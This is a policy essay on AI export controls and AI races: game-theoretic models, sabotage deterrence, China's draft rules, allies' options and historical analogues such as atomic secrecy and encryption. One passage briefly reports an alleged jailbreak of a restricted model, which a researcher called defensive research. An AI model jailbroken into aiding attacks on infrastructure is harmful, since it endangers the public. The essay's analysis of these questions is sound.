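Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. In this example, all of the added danger comes from teams learning about themselves, so two teams that already know their own capabilities are no safer if they hide them from each other.

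*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that information can also make a race safer. In the formula above, a leader that knows it is ahead by more than 1/2, as happens in a quarter of cases, already takes more care than an uninformed team would. Information can also correct mistakes. A leader that is ahead by 0.8 but believes it is ahead by 0.1 will choose a safety level of 0.1. Armstrong's model assumes that teams know the true odds, but states often don't. In the late 1950s, many Americans wrongly feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

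An access restriction can affect both the lead (Δ) and enmity (*e*). Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.6. If the restriction convinces the rival that it will get nothing from an American success, enmity might rise to 1, and safety would fall to 0.3. Slowing the rival would help by widening the lead, but the lead would have to double to 0.6 to restore the original safety. A restriction that delays the rival by a few months and sharply raises enmity could therefore make the race more dangerous.

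### Inspections that reveal too much

Two states might agree to restrict their models, but each would want to verify the other's compliance. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) argues that agreements often fail over verification. An inspection thorough enough to prove compliance can also show the inspector where a state's weapons are and how to defeat them. A state can safely accept a less thorough inspection, but it won't provide enough evidence of compliance.

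The two-state game shows how both problems can occur at once. With *b* at 4, a state that cheats on an agreement gets 4 if the other side doesn't notice, and 1 if the other side notices and opens too. A state that complies gets 3, so inspections have to catch at least a third of cheating to deter it. The agreement gives each state 2 more than mutual opening. Suppose inspections that caught all cheating would reveal secrets worth 9, and the loss is proportional to the detection rate. With inspections that catch a third of cheating, each state would lose 3, which is more than it gains from the agreement, so neither would accept them. If catching all cheating revealed secrets worth only 3, each state would lose 1 at the same detection rate, and both would sign.

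A promise not to publish weights is unusually easy to check, because anyone can see whether the files are on the internet. It is harder to check a promise not to sell quietly to selected foreign buyers. Checking a promise about internal models, or about their use by spy agencies, would probably require inspectors inside data centres, who might learn how the models work. An agreement on open release therefore looks more feasible than one on development, though it would not cover models that a government uses in secret.

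The leading state might also pay the other to hold back. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) explain why this works badly. If the leader pays all at once, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. If the leader pays in instalments, the leader will stop once the laggard is too far behind to catch up, and the laggard knows this from the start.

Sharing technology can work better because the laggard keeps up and can resume the race if the leader stops sharing. In return for the technology, the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research. Stafford and Trager compare this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. They find that the bargain can survive even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

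Whether the states can avoid a race also depends on the gap between them. Stafford and Trager find that when being first is worth a great deal, the states can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is very close has a good chance of winning, and one that is far behind poses too little threat for the leader to make a deal. A government whose restrictions widen its lead may therefore also lose its own reason to bargain.

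### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang write that a rival that could neither win the AI race nor trust an agreement might sabotage the leader's project, first with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, in the extreme case, with strikes on data centres. They argue that a state that expected such sabotage would not try to gain overwhelming dominance through AI. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

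The threat of sabotage has to be credible and do enough harm, but meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet. Suppose a finished project would cause the rival a loss of 100, sabotage works half the time, and retaliation would cause the rival a loss of 20. Sabotage is worthwhile if the rival thinks the project has more than a 40% chance of succeeding. The threat is more credible when the rival would lose more from a finished project.

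The larger the prize, the harder the leader is to deter. If the project is worth 100 to the leader and costs 10, the leader will start it unless sabotage has more than a 90% chance of succeeding. Nuclear retaliation deters because it would destroy far more than the attacker could gain, whereas a leader whose training run is sabotaged loses only what it spent on that run and can try again.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises another objection. A rival can count data centres from space, but it can't see whether the model inside is about to give its owner a decisive advantage. The rival might attack a harmless project, or miss a dangerous one that depends on a clever algorithm. Any attack on a data centre could also start a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to set out the steps of escalation in advance, which would reduce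 the danger of misunderstanding but wouldn't reveal what a model can do.

Access restrictions make observation harder, since a rival learns a great deal by using a released model. The rival can also see a restricted model as the weapon that will be used for the sabotage. Two of Reuters' sources said in July that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests.

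### Beijing's choices after June

China's Commerce Ministry had spent a month discussing limits on foreign access to AI models with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The limits might cover open and closed models, perhaps only future ones. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national-security offences. Three people described the meetings to Reuters, which could not establish whether any limits would take effect.

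TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* summarises a second, more specific report from that month. Officials were considering whether to stop foreigners from downloading the weights of the most advanced models while still letting them use those models online, which is the hosted option from the two-state game.

Moonshot then published the weights of Kimi K3. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, saw no sign of close scrutiny by regulators. Around the same time, Xi Jinping praised openness in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, but also called for early warning of risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

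ChinaTalk's contributors then tried to predict what would happen when a Chinese developer produced a model as strong as Mythos. In their first scenario, the developer publishes it. In the second, ministries and trusted companies get it first, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and the public gets a version with safeguards later. In the third, the state keeps the full model secret and lets the developer release a weakened one.

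| Contributor | Open release | Trusted users first | Secret state control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

Jordan argues that the benefits of open release, such as good publicity and damage to Western developers, are spread thinly across the Chinese state, while the harms fall on security services that don't want to share their hacking abilities. If he is right, the relevant *b* is that of the security services, which is lower than that of the country as a whole. He also points out that Chinese developers need revenue and have already begun to close some models. Aqib gave open release a higher probability after Kimi K3 came out without any fuss.

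Irene's historical evidence is that China kept its nuclear and satellite programmes secret for years. She thinks a model is easier to hide than a mine or a factory, since outsiders don't know how much computing power China has. The main obstacle to a secret AI programme is staffing. China has few star AI researchers, and the state might be reluctant to bring them into secret work because many have worked abroad.

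Outsiders might never know if the third scenario happened, so a lack of evidence for it is only weak evidence against it. For the same reason, counting public releases isn't a fair way to score the forecasts. Kimi K3 was not a proper test either, because it was still much worse at hacking than the newest American models.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 comes closer. Epoch AI's estimate of how far it lags on hacking tasks would put it near the best closed models of the spring, when Mythos Preview appeared. Its weights became public in October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The release looks most like the first scenario, but it came just as Beijing was proposing new rules.

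### The October draft

On 16 October the Ministries of Commerce and Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. The draft would ban the export of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). Consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's briefing *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the changes as proposals. But one rule took effect immediately and applies until the final list comes into force: anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the export with the Commerce Ministry.

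The draft would require a licence to export a large model's weights or other core technology if the model passes any of three thresholds. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) compares these thresholds with existing Chinese models.

| Threshold | Chinese models that pass it |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training | None released by 20 October; the largest used about a fifth of that |
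| 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 |
| Among the world's top ten on any of several measures | Unclear, because rankings disagree |

The Biden administration used the first threshold for its own control on weights. The second is easier to avoid, since a developer could keep a model just below 2 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk also points out that a developer with a very large model has a reason to publish it before the rule becomes final, because the controls don't cover technology that is already public.

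How much the draft would restrict depends on the form in which a model leaves China.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online service or app hosted by the developer | Not covered |
| Weights already published | Not covered |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence or similar |
| Provider's own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| A customer's computers abroad | Licence needed if the model passes a threshold |

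Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that officials have not published all the details of the simpler procedures. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to the state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing. At least two leading developers could therefore continue to publish their models.

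The Commerce Ministry gave its reasons in a Q&A, reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). It said that AI tools that generate malicious code could help someone attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry or government systems, and would threaten both China and humanity if criminals or other non-state groups obtained them. It also said it wanted to encourage open-source development, was following international practice and was not targeting any country. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get further help with technology exports for joint projects.

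The first reason fits a low *b*. The draft would ban exports of certain tools for generating malicious code and require licences for some that find software flaws. But the fear of attackers explains the controls on large models less well, because a foreign company would need a licence to run a covered model privately, while a developer could expect quick approval to publish the same model for everyone, including attackers.

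Protecting valuable technology better explains that part. ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models as mainly about intellectual property, and says that Beijing has recently used the list for technologies that give it leverage over other countries. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a precedent from 2020, when Beijing put algorithms on the list after Washington threatened to ban TikTok if the app's American business stayed in Chinese hands.

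The ministry may also want to be able to restrict releases later. If developers have to register or apply before publishing, officials learn about a release in advance and could make approval harder for a model that frightened them. For now, their treatment of open releases suggests that they think *b* is above 3 for most models, though the July talks suggest that some officials expect *b* to fall.

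None of this proves that Beijing was responding to the American restrictions. The talks began around the time of Lutnick's first letter, but China was already moving towards tighter control. In April it had ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. The sources also said that Chinese officials feared Mythos itself, and the officials would have feared it even if Anthropic had sold it to everyone. The draft covers solar panels and gene therapies as well as AI. The American order may still have affected the timing.

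### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments are also negotiating. After Xi visited Washington in September, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology. Neither quoted passage limits what a developer may build or publish.

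Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides share good methods for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called more generally for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

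This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument. An incident channel needs no inspectors and exposes only what each side chooses to report. A rule about military decisions would be very hard to verify, and it remains an oral understanding. But the two governments have been negotiating for only a few months, so they may have started with the easy subjects.

Talking could help if *b* is about 2, because each state then needs only enough confidence that the other will restrict. But Robert Aumann (1990), in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*, identifies a difficulty with promises in games of this type. A state that secretly plans to open gets 2 if the other restricts and only 1 if the other opens. It therefore wants the other to restrict, and will promise to restrict just as a state that intended to do so would. Visible steps are more convincing. If China stopped publishing the weights of its strongest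 models while the United States kept its own restricted, each could see, without inspections, that the other was complying.

A bargain like Stafford and Trager's would require the United States to offer technology in return. The most obvious offer is advanced chips, since a shortage of computing power still limits Chinese developers. The United States already licenses sales of some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, but after the Shenzhen meeting Bessent said that it would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to the country.

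## How allies and foreign customers respond

In June 2026, most allies and foreign companies, unlike rival states, did not expect to lose access to American models. *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) reports that India's largest IT services company, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), had agreed to take 50,000 Claude licences shortly before the Commerce Department's order. India had also just joined Project Glasswing. TCS could still use its licences because Anthropic's older models stayed on sale, but the order disrupted developers and security companies that had begun building products around Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

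### The value of a second source

Suppose a customer would lose 100 if its supplier cut it off, and a second source that would prevent the whole loss costs 10 a year. If the chance of a cut-off each year is *p*, the customer expects to lose 100*p* a year without the second source, so the second source is worth buying when *p* is above 10%.

Most second sources offer less protection than this. If the substitute prevents only 60% of the loss, *p* has to exceed about 17%. If half of all cut-offs would hit both suppliers at once, perhaps because both are American, *p* has to exceed 20%. Woodward and Rogoyski note that companies using Anthropic's models through the major cloud platforms lost them on every platform at the same time, because the order applied to the developer.

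A single suspension can raise the customer's estimate of *p* for years. Suppose the customer estimates *p* by dividing cut-offs by years, and starts as if it had seen half a cut-off in ten years, which gives 5%. After a year with one cut-off, the estimate is 1.5/11, or 13.6%, so the customer buys the second source. The estimate falls below 10% only after five more years without a cut-off. By then the customer has adapted its software, and if the second source costs only 2 a year to keep, the customer will keep it as long as *p* is above 2%.

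This depends on how sure the customer was beforehand. A customer as confident as if it had already seen five cut-offs in a hundred years would raise its estimate of the yearly risk only from 5% to 5.9%, and would buy nothing. But few customers could have been that sure, since the United States had never applied export controls to a model in this way.

The June suspension was also somewhat reassuring because it lasted only 19 days. If the customer concluded that a cut-off would last weeks and cause a loss of 50 instead of 100, the expected loss at a 13.6% probability would be only 6.8, so a second source would not be worth its price of 10. Allies could reasonably draw either lesson from the suspension.

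The supplier can benefit from these fears without cutting anyone off. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) calls this "withdrawal leverage". Once an institution has built its work around one family of models, the possibility that the supplier will suspend access or raise the price weakens the institution's bargaining position.

### Coercion and fragmentation

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model how a country can use control of a service to coerce others. Their main application is financial services, such as payment systems, which work better the more people use them. Foreign governments move first, by subsidising domestic alternatives or limiting use of the dominant country's service. The dominant country then makes each foreign company a take-it-or-leave-it offer: accept its demands or lose access.

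The dominant country's power over a foreign company is the gap between what the company earns with the country's service and what it would earn without it. The dominant country therefore wants foreigners to rely on its service and neglect their own, while foreign governments want their companies to have a good alternative.

In an invented example, a country's companies earn 10 with the foreign service and 6 with a well-developed home alternative. If they rely on the foreign service, the home alternative weakens and would earn them only 4. The supplier can then demand up to 6 in money or political concessions, which leaves the country with 4. A government that expects this keeps its companies off the service. The supplier does better if it can commit in advance to demanding less.

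| Most the supplier may take | Country keeps by staying | Country gets by leaving | Supplier gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4 | 6 | 0, because the country leaves |
| 50% of earnings | 5 | 6 | 0, because the country leaves |
| 30% of earnings | 7 | 6 | 3 |

Clayton and colleagues prove a similar result for a large number of countries. A supplier and its customers are both better off when the supplier commits to taking a small enough share than when it makes no commitment.

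Countries that leave also hurt those that stay. Suppose ten countries use the service under the 30% limit, and each departure lowers what the service earns for the others by 0.5. A country that leaves because it distrusts the promise gives up 1 and takes 0.35 from each of the other nine, a loss it has no reason to consider. After three departures, the remaining countries keep only 5.95 each, so they leave too. Every country then has 6 instead of 7, and the supplier gets nothing.

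Partial diversification can avoid much of this damage, because a supplier's power grows disproportionately as it approaches full control of an input. Clayton and colleagues stress the difference between controlling 95% and 85%. If suppliers are moderately good substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 3), losing one with a share *s* of spending multiplies the cost of the same service by 1/√(1 − *s*), which is about 4.5 at a 95% share and 2.6 at 85%. Cutting the share from 55% to 45% helps much less, lowering the multiple from 1.49 to 1.35. An ally that relies almost entirely on American models could therefore gain a good deal of security by moving a tenth of its work elsewhere.

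The model assumes that one country is dominant and that foreign governments don't coordinate and can't build a new alternative after the cut-off. In the basic version, the other countries are identical, and each chooses to stop using the service entirely. The general version predicts only a tendency in that direction. The threat is also easy to carry out, because it targets one small company at a time and the dominant country loses nothing by excluding that company. A country that cuts off every foreigner at once loses much more.

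This partly applies to frontier models. Developers spread the cost of training over all their users, so if each country built its own model, each would have to pay that cost again. But the June order made no demands of allies, so a promise to make smaller demands would not have prevented it. Allies need a limit on the cut-offs themselves, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

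### What allies can build, buy or negotiate

A state can train its own model, run open-weight models domestically, buy from several suppliers or bargain for guaranteed access. The costs in the first three rows below are Woodward and Rogoyski's rough estimates.

| Choice | Likely cost | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | $1–3 billion per model by late 2027, plus data centres | The chips are foreign, and the next model costs more |
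| Run open or licensed models on domestic computers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | The models may trail the frontier, and new releases may stop |
| Adapt an open model to national needs | Under $10 million per model | The underlying model comes from elsewhere |
| Use several suppliers | Extra contracts, testing and software | One order may stop them all |
| Negotiate guaranteed access | Political or commercial concessions | The supplier may break its promise |

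Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability. Britain is spending £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030, but its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. They also cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70% had a foreign partner, usually an American one. A country whose national data centre uses American chips and software still depends on the United States, though now for those inputs.

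AI capabilities become much cheaper to reproduce as they age. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a training run that needs $2 billion of computing today would cost about $250 million in two years. A determined state can therefore build a model that trails the frontier. Such a model would be good enough to sort security alerts and review much ordinary code, but perhaps not to stop an attacker who has the newest model.

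In the planning model of *Sovereign AI* (2025), a state's control over its models depends on its data and computing infrastructure as well as its direct spending on models, so spending on models alone achieves less than it seems to. The model also applies the same penalty to every unit of exposure to foreign suppliers, although its formula allows the penalty to rise with exposure. Clayton and colleagues' result on near-total control suggests that a rising penalty is more realistic. Some states may reasonably not seek control and rely on their allies' AI instead, as some do in *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a preliminary model without numbers.

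Open weights provide a fallback that no supplier can switch off. Grogan (2026) made this argument in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, three months before the June order. He also claimed that open models have caught up with the frontier. That is too strong, since researchers have measured lags of several months on hacking tasks, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The fallback only works if a government stores the weights itself and owns enough chips to run them. If it rents an open model from a foreign host, the host can still close its account.

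Many European companies use several AI suppliers. In the Reuters article *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French analytics company ChapsVision said they already mixed American, Chinese and European models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the US president similarly told national-security agencies in a June 2026 memorandum to use models from diverse suppliers and keep control of their own systems.

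Governments have also bargained. Five days after the order, G7 leaders in Évian discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", as Clubic reported in *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). The European Union had more reason than most to want such a scheme. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost the offer within days. After Washington lifted the controls, a European Commission spokesman said the EU wanted to intensify its talks with Anthropic but would not negotiate over its laws.

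A state bargains better if it has a fallback or controls something the other side needs. A British minister told the House of Lords that the government wanted to hold technologies "that no one else can do without", according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. Europe has some leverage through the Dutch company ASML, the world leader in machines that print advanced chips. Being a large customer helps less. India is Claude's second-largest market, but Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative* puts its share of use at only 5.8%. The United Arab Emirates got its large American-backed computing project partly by accepting limits on cooperation with China, the sort of concession that Clayton and colleagues' model predicts.

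### Do restrictions push allies towards Chinese models?

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that allies and foreign customers do turn to Chinese models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and a day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The paper says "none of this was coincidence". The timing and marketing may well have been deliberate, but a large model takes longer than a day to train, so work on GLM-5.2 must have begun before the order. Z.ai's release also shows only that a Chinese developer offered a model, not that an ally adopted it.

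| Decision | When | Evidence that the order caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens, Renault, Orange and ChapsVision use a mix of models | Before the order | None, though Reuters says the curbs are speeding up such efforts |
| India plans a larger budget for domestic models | Before the order | None |
| Rio publishes a model based on Qwen | Two days after | Perhaps the timing, but hardly the choice of Qwen |
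| Japan's Sakana advertises a model free of export-control risk | Within three weeks | Some, but the model is Japanese |
| The EU seeks access to Mythos | Before and after | It moved towards an American supplier |

Graylin and Rosenwasser also mention that Singapore's national model and the Emirati model K2-Think build on Qwen, but they give no dates, so these cases aren't evidence that the order had an effect. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) says that French and German intelligence agencies now work with European companies. It doesn't date those partnerships either, and they favor European suppliers over Chinese as well as American ones.

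The broadest figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many AI models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models' share of its traffic rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. Low prices can explain much of this rise, particularly as CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, says that Chinese AI has also won customers in the United States.

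The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* makes the claim more cautiously, predicting that countries may turn elsewhere, probably to China. That is plausible because most strong open models are Chinese. But the dated cases come from the order's first three weeks, and a ministry or large company usually takes much longer to change suppliers.

Contracts signed from July onwards would be better evidence, but Kimi K3 appeared that month and gave all customers a new reason to choose a Chinese model. To separate its effect from the order's, researchers could compare foreign customers with similar American ones. Both groups could switch to Kimi K3, but only the foreign customers had to fear an order based on nationality. If their adoption of Chinese models outpaced the Americans' by more after June than before, the order would be a likely cause.

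### Foreign staff

The June order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite estimates that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, and that up to 70% of technical staff at leading developers are foreign-born. Some of these people are now U.S. citizens, so an order based on nationality would cover only part of this group.

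A foreign engineer faces a similar calculation to a customer's. Suppose she values a job at an American developer at 20 more than a similar job at home, would lose 15 by moving between countries, and would lose 100 if an order barred her from the models she works on. If she already lives in the United States, she would lose 35 by leaving, so she stays unless the chance of such an order is above 35%. If she is still at home, she would gain only 5 by taking the American job, so a chance of just over 5% is enough to keep her there. An order like the one in June should therefore reduce recruitment well before it causes resignations.

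The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States was falling before the June order. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Stanford report that it has dropped by 89% since 2017, including an 80% decline in 2025. The order gives anyone considering an American job offer another reason to refuse. Comparing how often foreigners and Americans declined these offers after June would show how much the order mattered.

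Companies can move too, but restrictions are more likely to affect where people start new companies than to drive out existing ones. A developer gains little by moving its foreign staff to London or Toronto if it still trains the model in the United States, because the June order applied to foreigners everywhere. A founder who has not yet trained a model can avoid the restrictions by starting elsewhere, though chips and investors are harder to find outside the United States. If some of the researchers who stay away from the United States are Chinese, they may also relieve the shortage of experts that limits Beijing's programme.

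### The case that allies gain from restriction

Washington can reply that allies would lose more if dangerous capabilities spread. Tech Policy Press says that officials acted partly because they suspected that entities in China could use American models to attack critical infrastructure in the United States. European power grids and banks are vulnerable to similar attacks. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the controls, accept that a model like Mythos could give a hostile user real advantages if its safeguards failed.

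In the following invented example, a restriction delays attackers and so reduces the damage they do to an ally.

| Policy | Damage from attacks | Loss from lack of access | Total loss to the ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| All foreigners excluded | 24 | 9 | 33 |
| Allies exempt | 25 | 1 | 26 |

Excluding everyone helps the ally only if it prevents more than 9 units of damage. In this example, exempting allies is better, even though slightly more leaks to attackers. The reply therefore supports keeping models from rivals much more strongly than it supports the blanket order of June, unless allies leak so much that exempting them defeats the purpose. The reply is also weaker if the original danger was small, and Tech Policy Press reports that at least one security researcher who saw the work behind the supposed jailbreak called it defensive research.

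The shutdown was too short to settle the matter, but Project Glasswing offers a fairer test. Anthropic planned an expansion covering more than 15 countries. Researchers could compare allied hospitals, banks and utilities inside the programme with similar ones outside it, counting the serious flaws each group repaired and the break-ins it suffered. A large difference would mean that exclusion does allies real harm. Washington's case for the restriction would be stronger if investigators traced attacks to access that had leaked from allied organisations, or found that attackers had waited many months for an equivalent model. If the attackers had instead downloaded an open equivalent, the restriction would have given allies little protection.

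## Atomic secrets, encryption, satellites and chips compared with the predictions

The June 2026 shutdown lasted 19 days, which was too short for most of the predicted responses to occur. But the United States has restricted other technologies for years or decades, including atomic weapons, encryption software, communications satellites and advanced chips. These four cases can be used to check five predictions that follow from the models.

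| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Firms design products that just meet the limit | They stay far below the limit or leave the market |
| Allies that lose access build their own version | They go without |
| Rivals treat silence as information | They miss the silence or misread it |
| When a control closes one channel, leaks move to another that is still open | The total flow falls by as much as the closed channel carried |
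| Governments loosen controls once substitutes spread | Controls outlast good substitutes, or loosen before there are any |

### Atomic weapons

In January 1939 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, published evidence that they had split uranium atoms, a process called fission. Physicists wrote nearly a hundred papers about fission within a year. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that it might make a bomb possible and asked colleagues to keep their results secret. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway, and the physicists in New York then published too. Like a developer in the waiting game, they gained little by holding back if a competitor published.

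In 1940 American scientists set up a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit to review papers on fission before journals printed them. The committee had no legal power, but most authors cooperated, and by the end of the year American journals had almost stopped printing such papers.

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and reported it in an American journal. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, Flerov visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and the leading physicists in the field had stopped publishing on fission at all. He concluded that they were working in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme.

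This inference was reasonable but not certain, because the war had also taken many physicists away to work on radar. Suppose Flerov first thought there was a 20% chance that the Americans were trying to build a bomb. If the papers had a 90% chance of vanishing with a bomb programme and a 30% chance without one, their disappearance would raise his estimate to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or 43%.

Soviet intelligence had better evidence, because its agents in London had learned in autumn 1941 of a secret British report that concluded a uranium bomb was feasible. The Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942, but it is unclear how much Flerov's letter contributed to the decision.

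The halt in publication may have done more to slow Germany, its original target. Enrico Fermi and Szilard found in 1940 that very pure graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor, and they kept the result secret. German physicists tested less pure graphite, rejected it and relied on scarce heavy water from Norway. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, because the German army also had other reasons not to fund a large bomb programme.

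After journals stopped publishing the results, the Soviet Union got them from spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Two months later, the US government published a general account of how it had made the bomb, and a Soviet publisher printed it in translation. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. The CIA had thought the most likely date was mid-1953.

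David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. If so, the spies shortened the American monopoly by two or three years. Besides American secrecy, a shortage of uranium slowed the Soviet programme. Its first reactor relied partly on uranium seized in Germany.

The United States also cut off Britain, an ally that had helped build the bomb. The McMahon Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, banned sharing atomic weapons information with any foreign country, despite wartime promises to Britain. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. Britain tested one off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952, just over six years after the Act. William Penney, who led the design, had worked at Los Alamos, so although the Act cut Britain off from new American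 work, its scientists could still use what they already knew.

The Act was only part of the reason Britain built its own bomb. Britain had approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, before the Act, and many of its leaders wanted a British bomb regardless of US policy. The Act's main effect was to make Britain repeat work its ally had already done. When Winston Churchill returned to office in 1951, he found that the previous government had spent nearly £100 million on the project without telling Parliament.

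The United States loosened its law only after Britain had its own weapons. Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. On 3 July 1958, almost twelve years after the cut-off, the United States and Britain signed an agreement that let them share weapon designs again. Britain now had something to offer, and the Soviet satellite had made American officials more eager for help from allies. Having a substitute therefore helped an ally regain access, but it didn't help the rival, since the Soviet Union had had its own bomb since 1949 and the United States never loosened the control for it.

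### Encryption

An encryption program scrambles a message with a key, which is a string of bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 128-bit key has 2<sup>88</sup> (about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>) times as many, far too many for any search.

The United States classed encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. In 1992 software companies and the NSA agreed on quick approval for mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, then produced two versions, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

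The 40-bit limit soon offered little protection. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message protected by Netscape's foreign version in eight days, using about 120 computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours. By then the government had begun to let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop a way for officials to recover the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

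Anyone determined to have strong encryption already had it. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program, in June 1991, and copies spread abroad over the internet within days. The US government investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charges.

Printed books were an even more open channel, because the export controls on encryption software did not cover paper. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could export a textbook containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code on it. In 1997 PGP's developers legally exported their source code as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned several thousand pages to rebuild the program.

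Foreign companies also filled the gap. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 with strong encryption. This fits the second prediction, although some of these companies would have made such products anyway.

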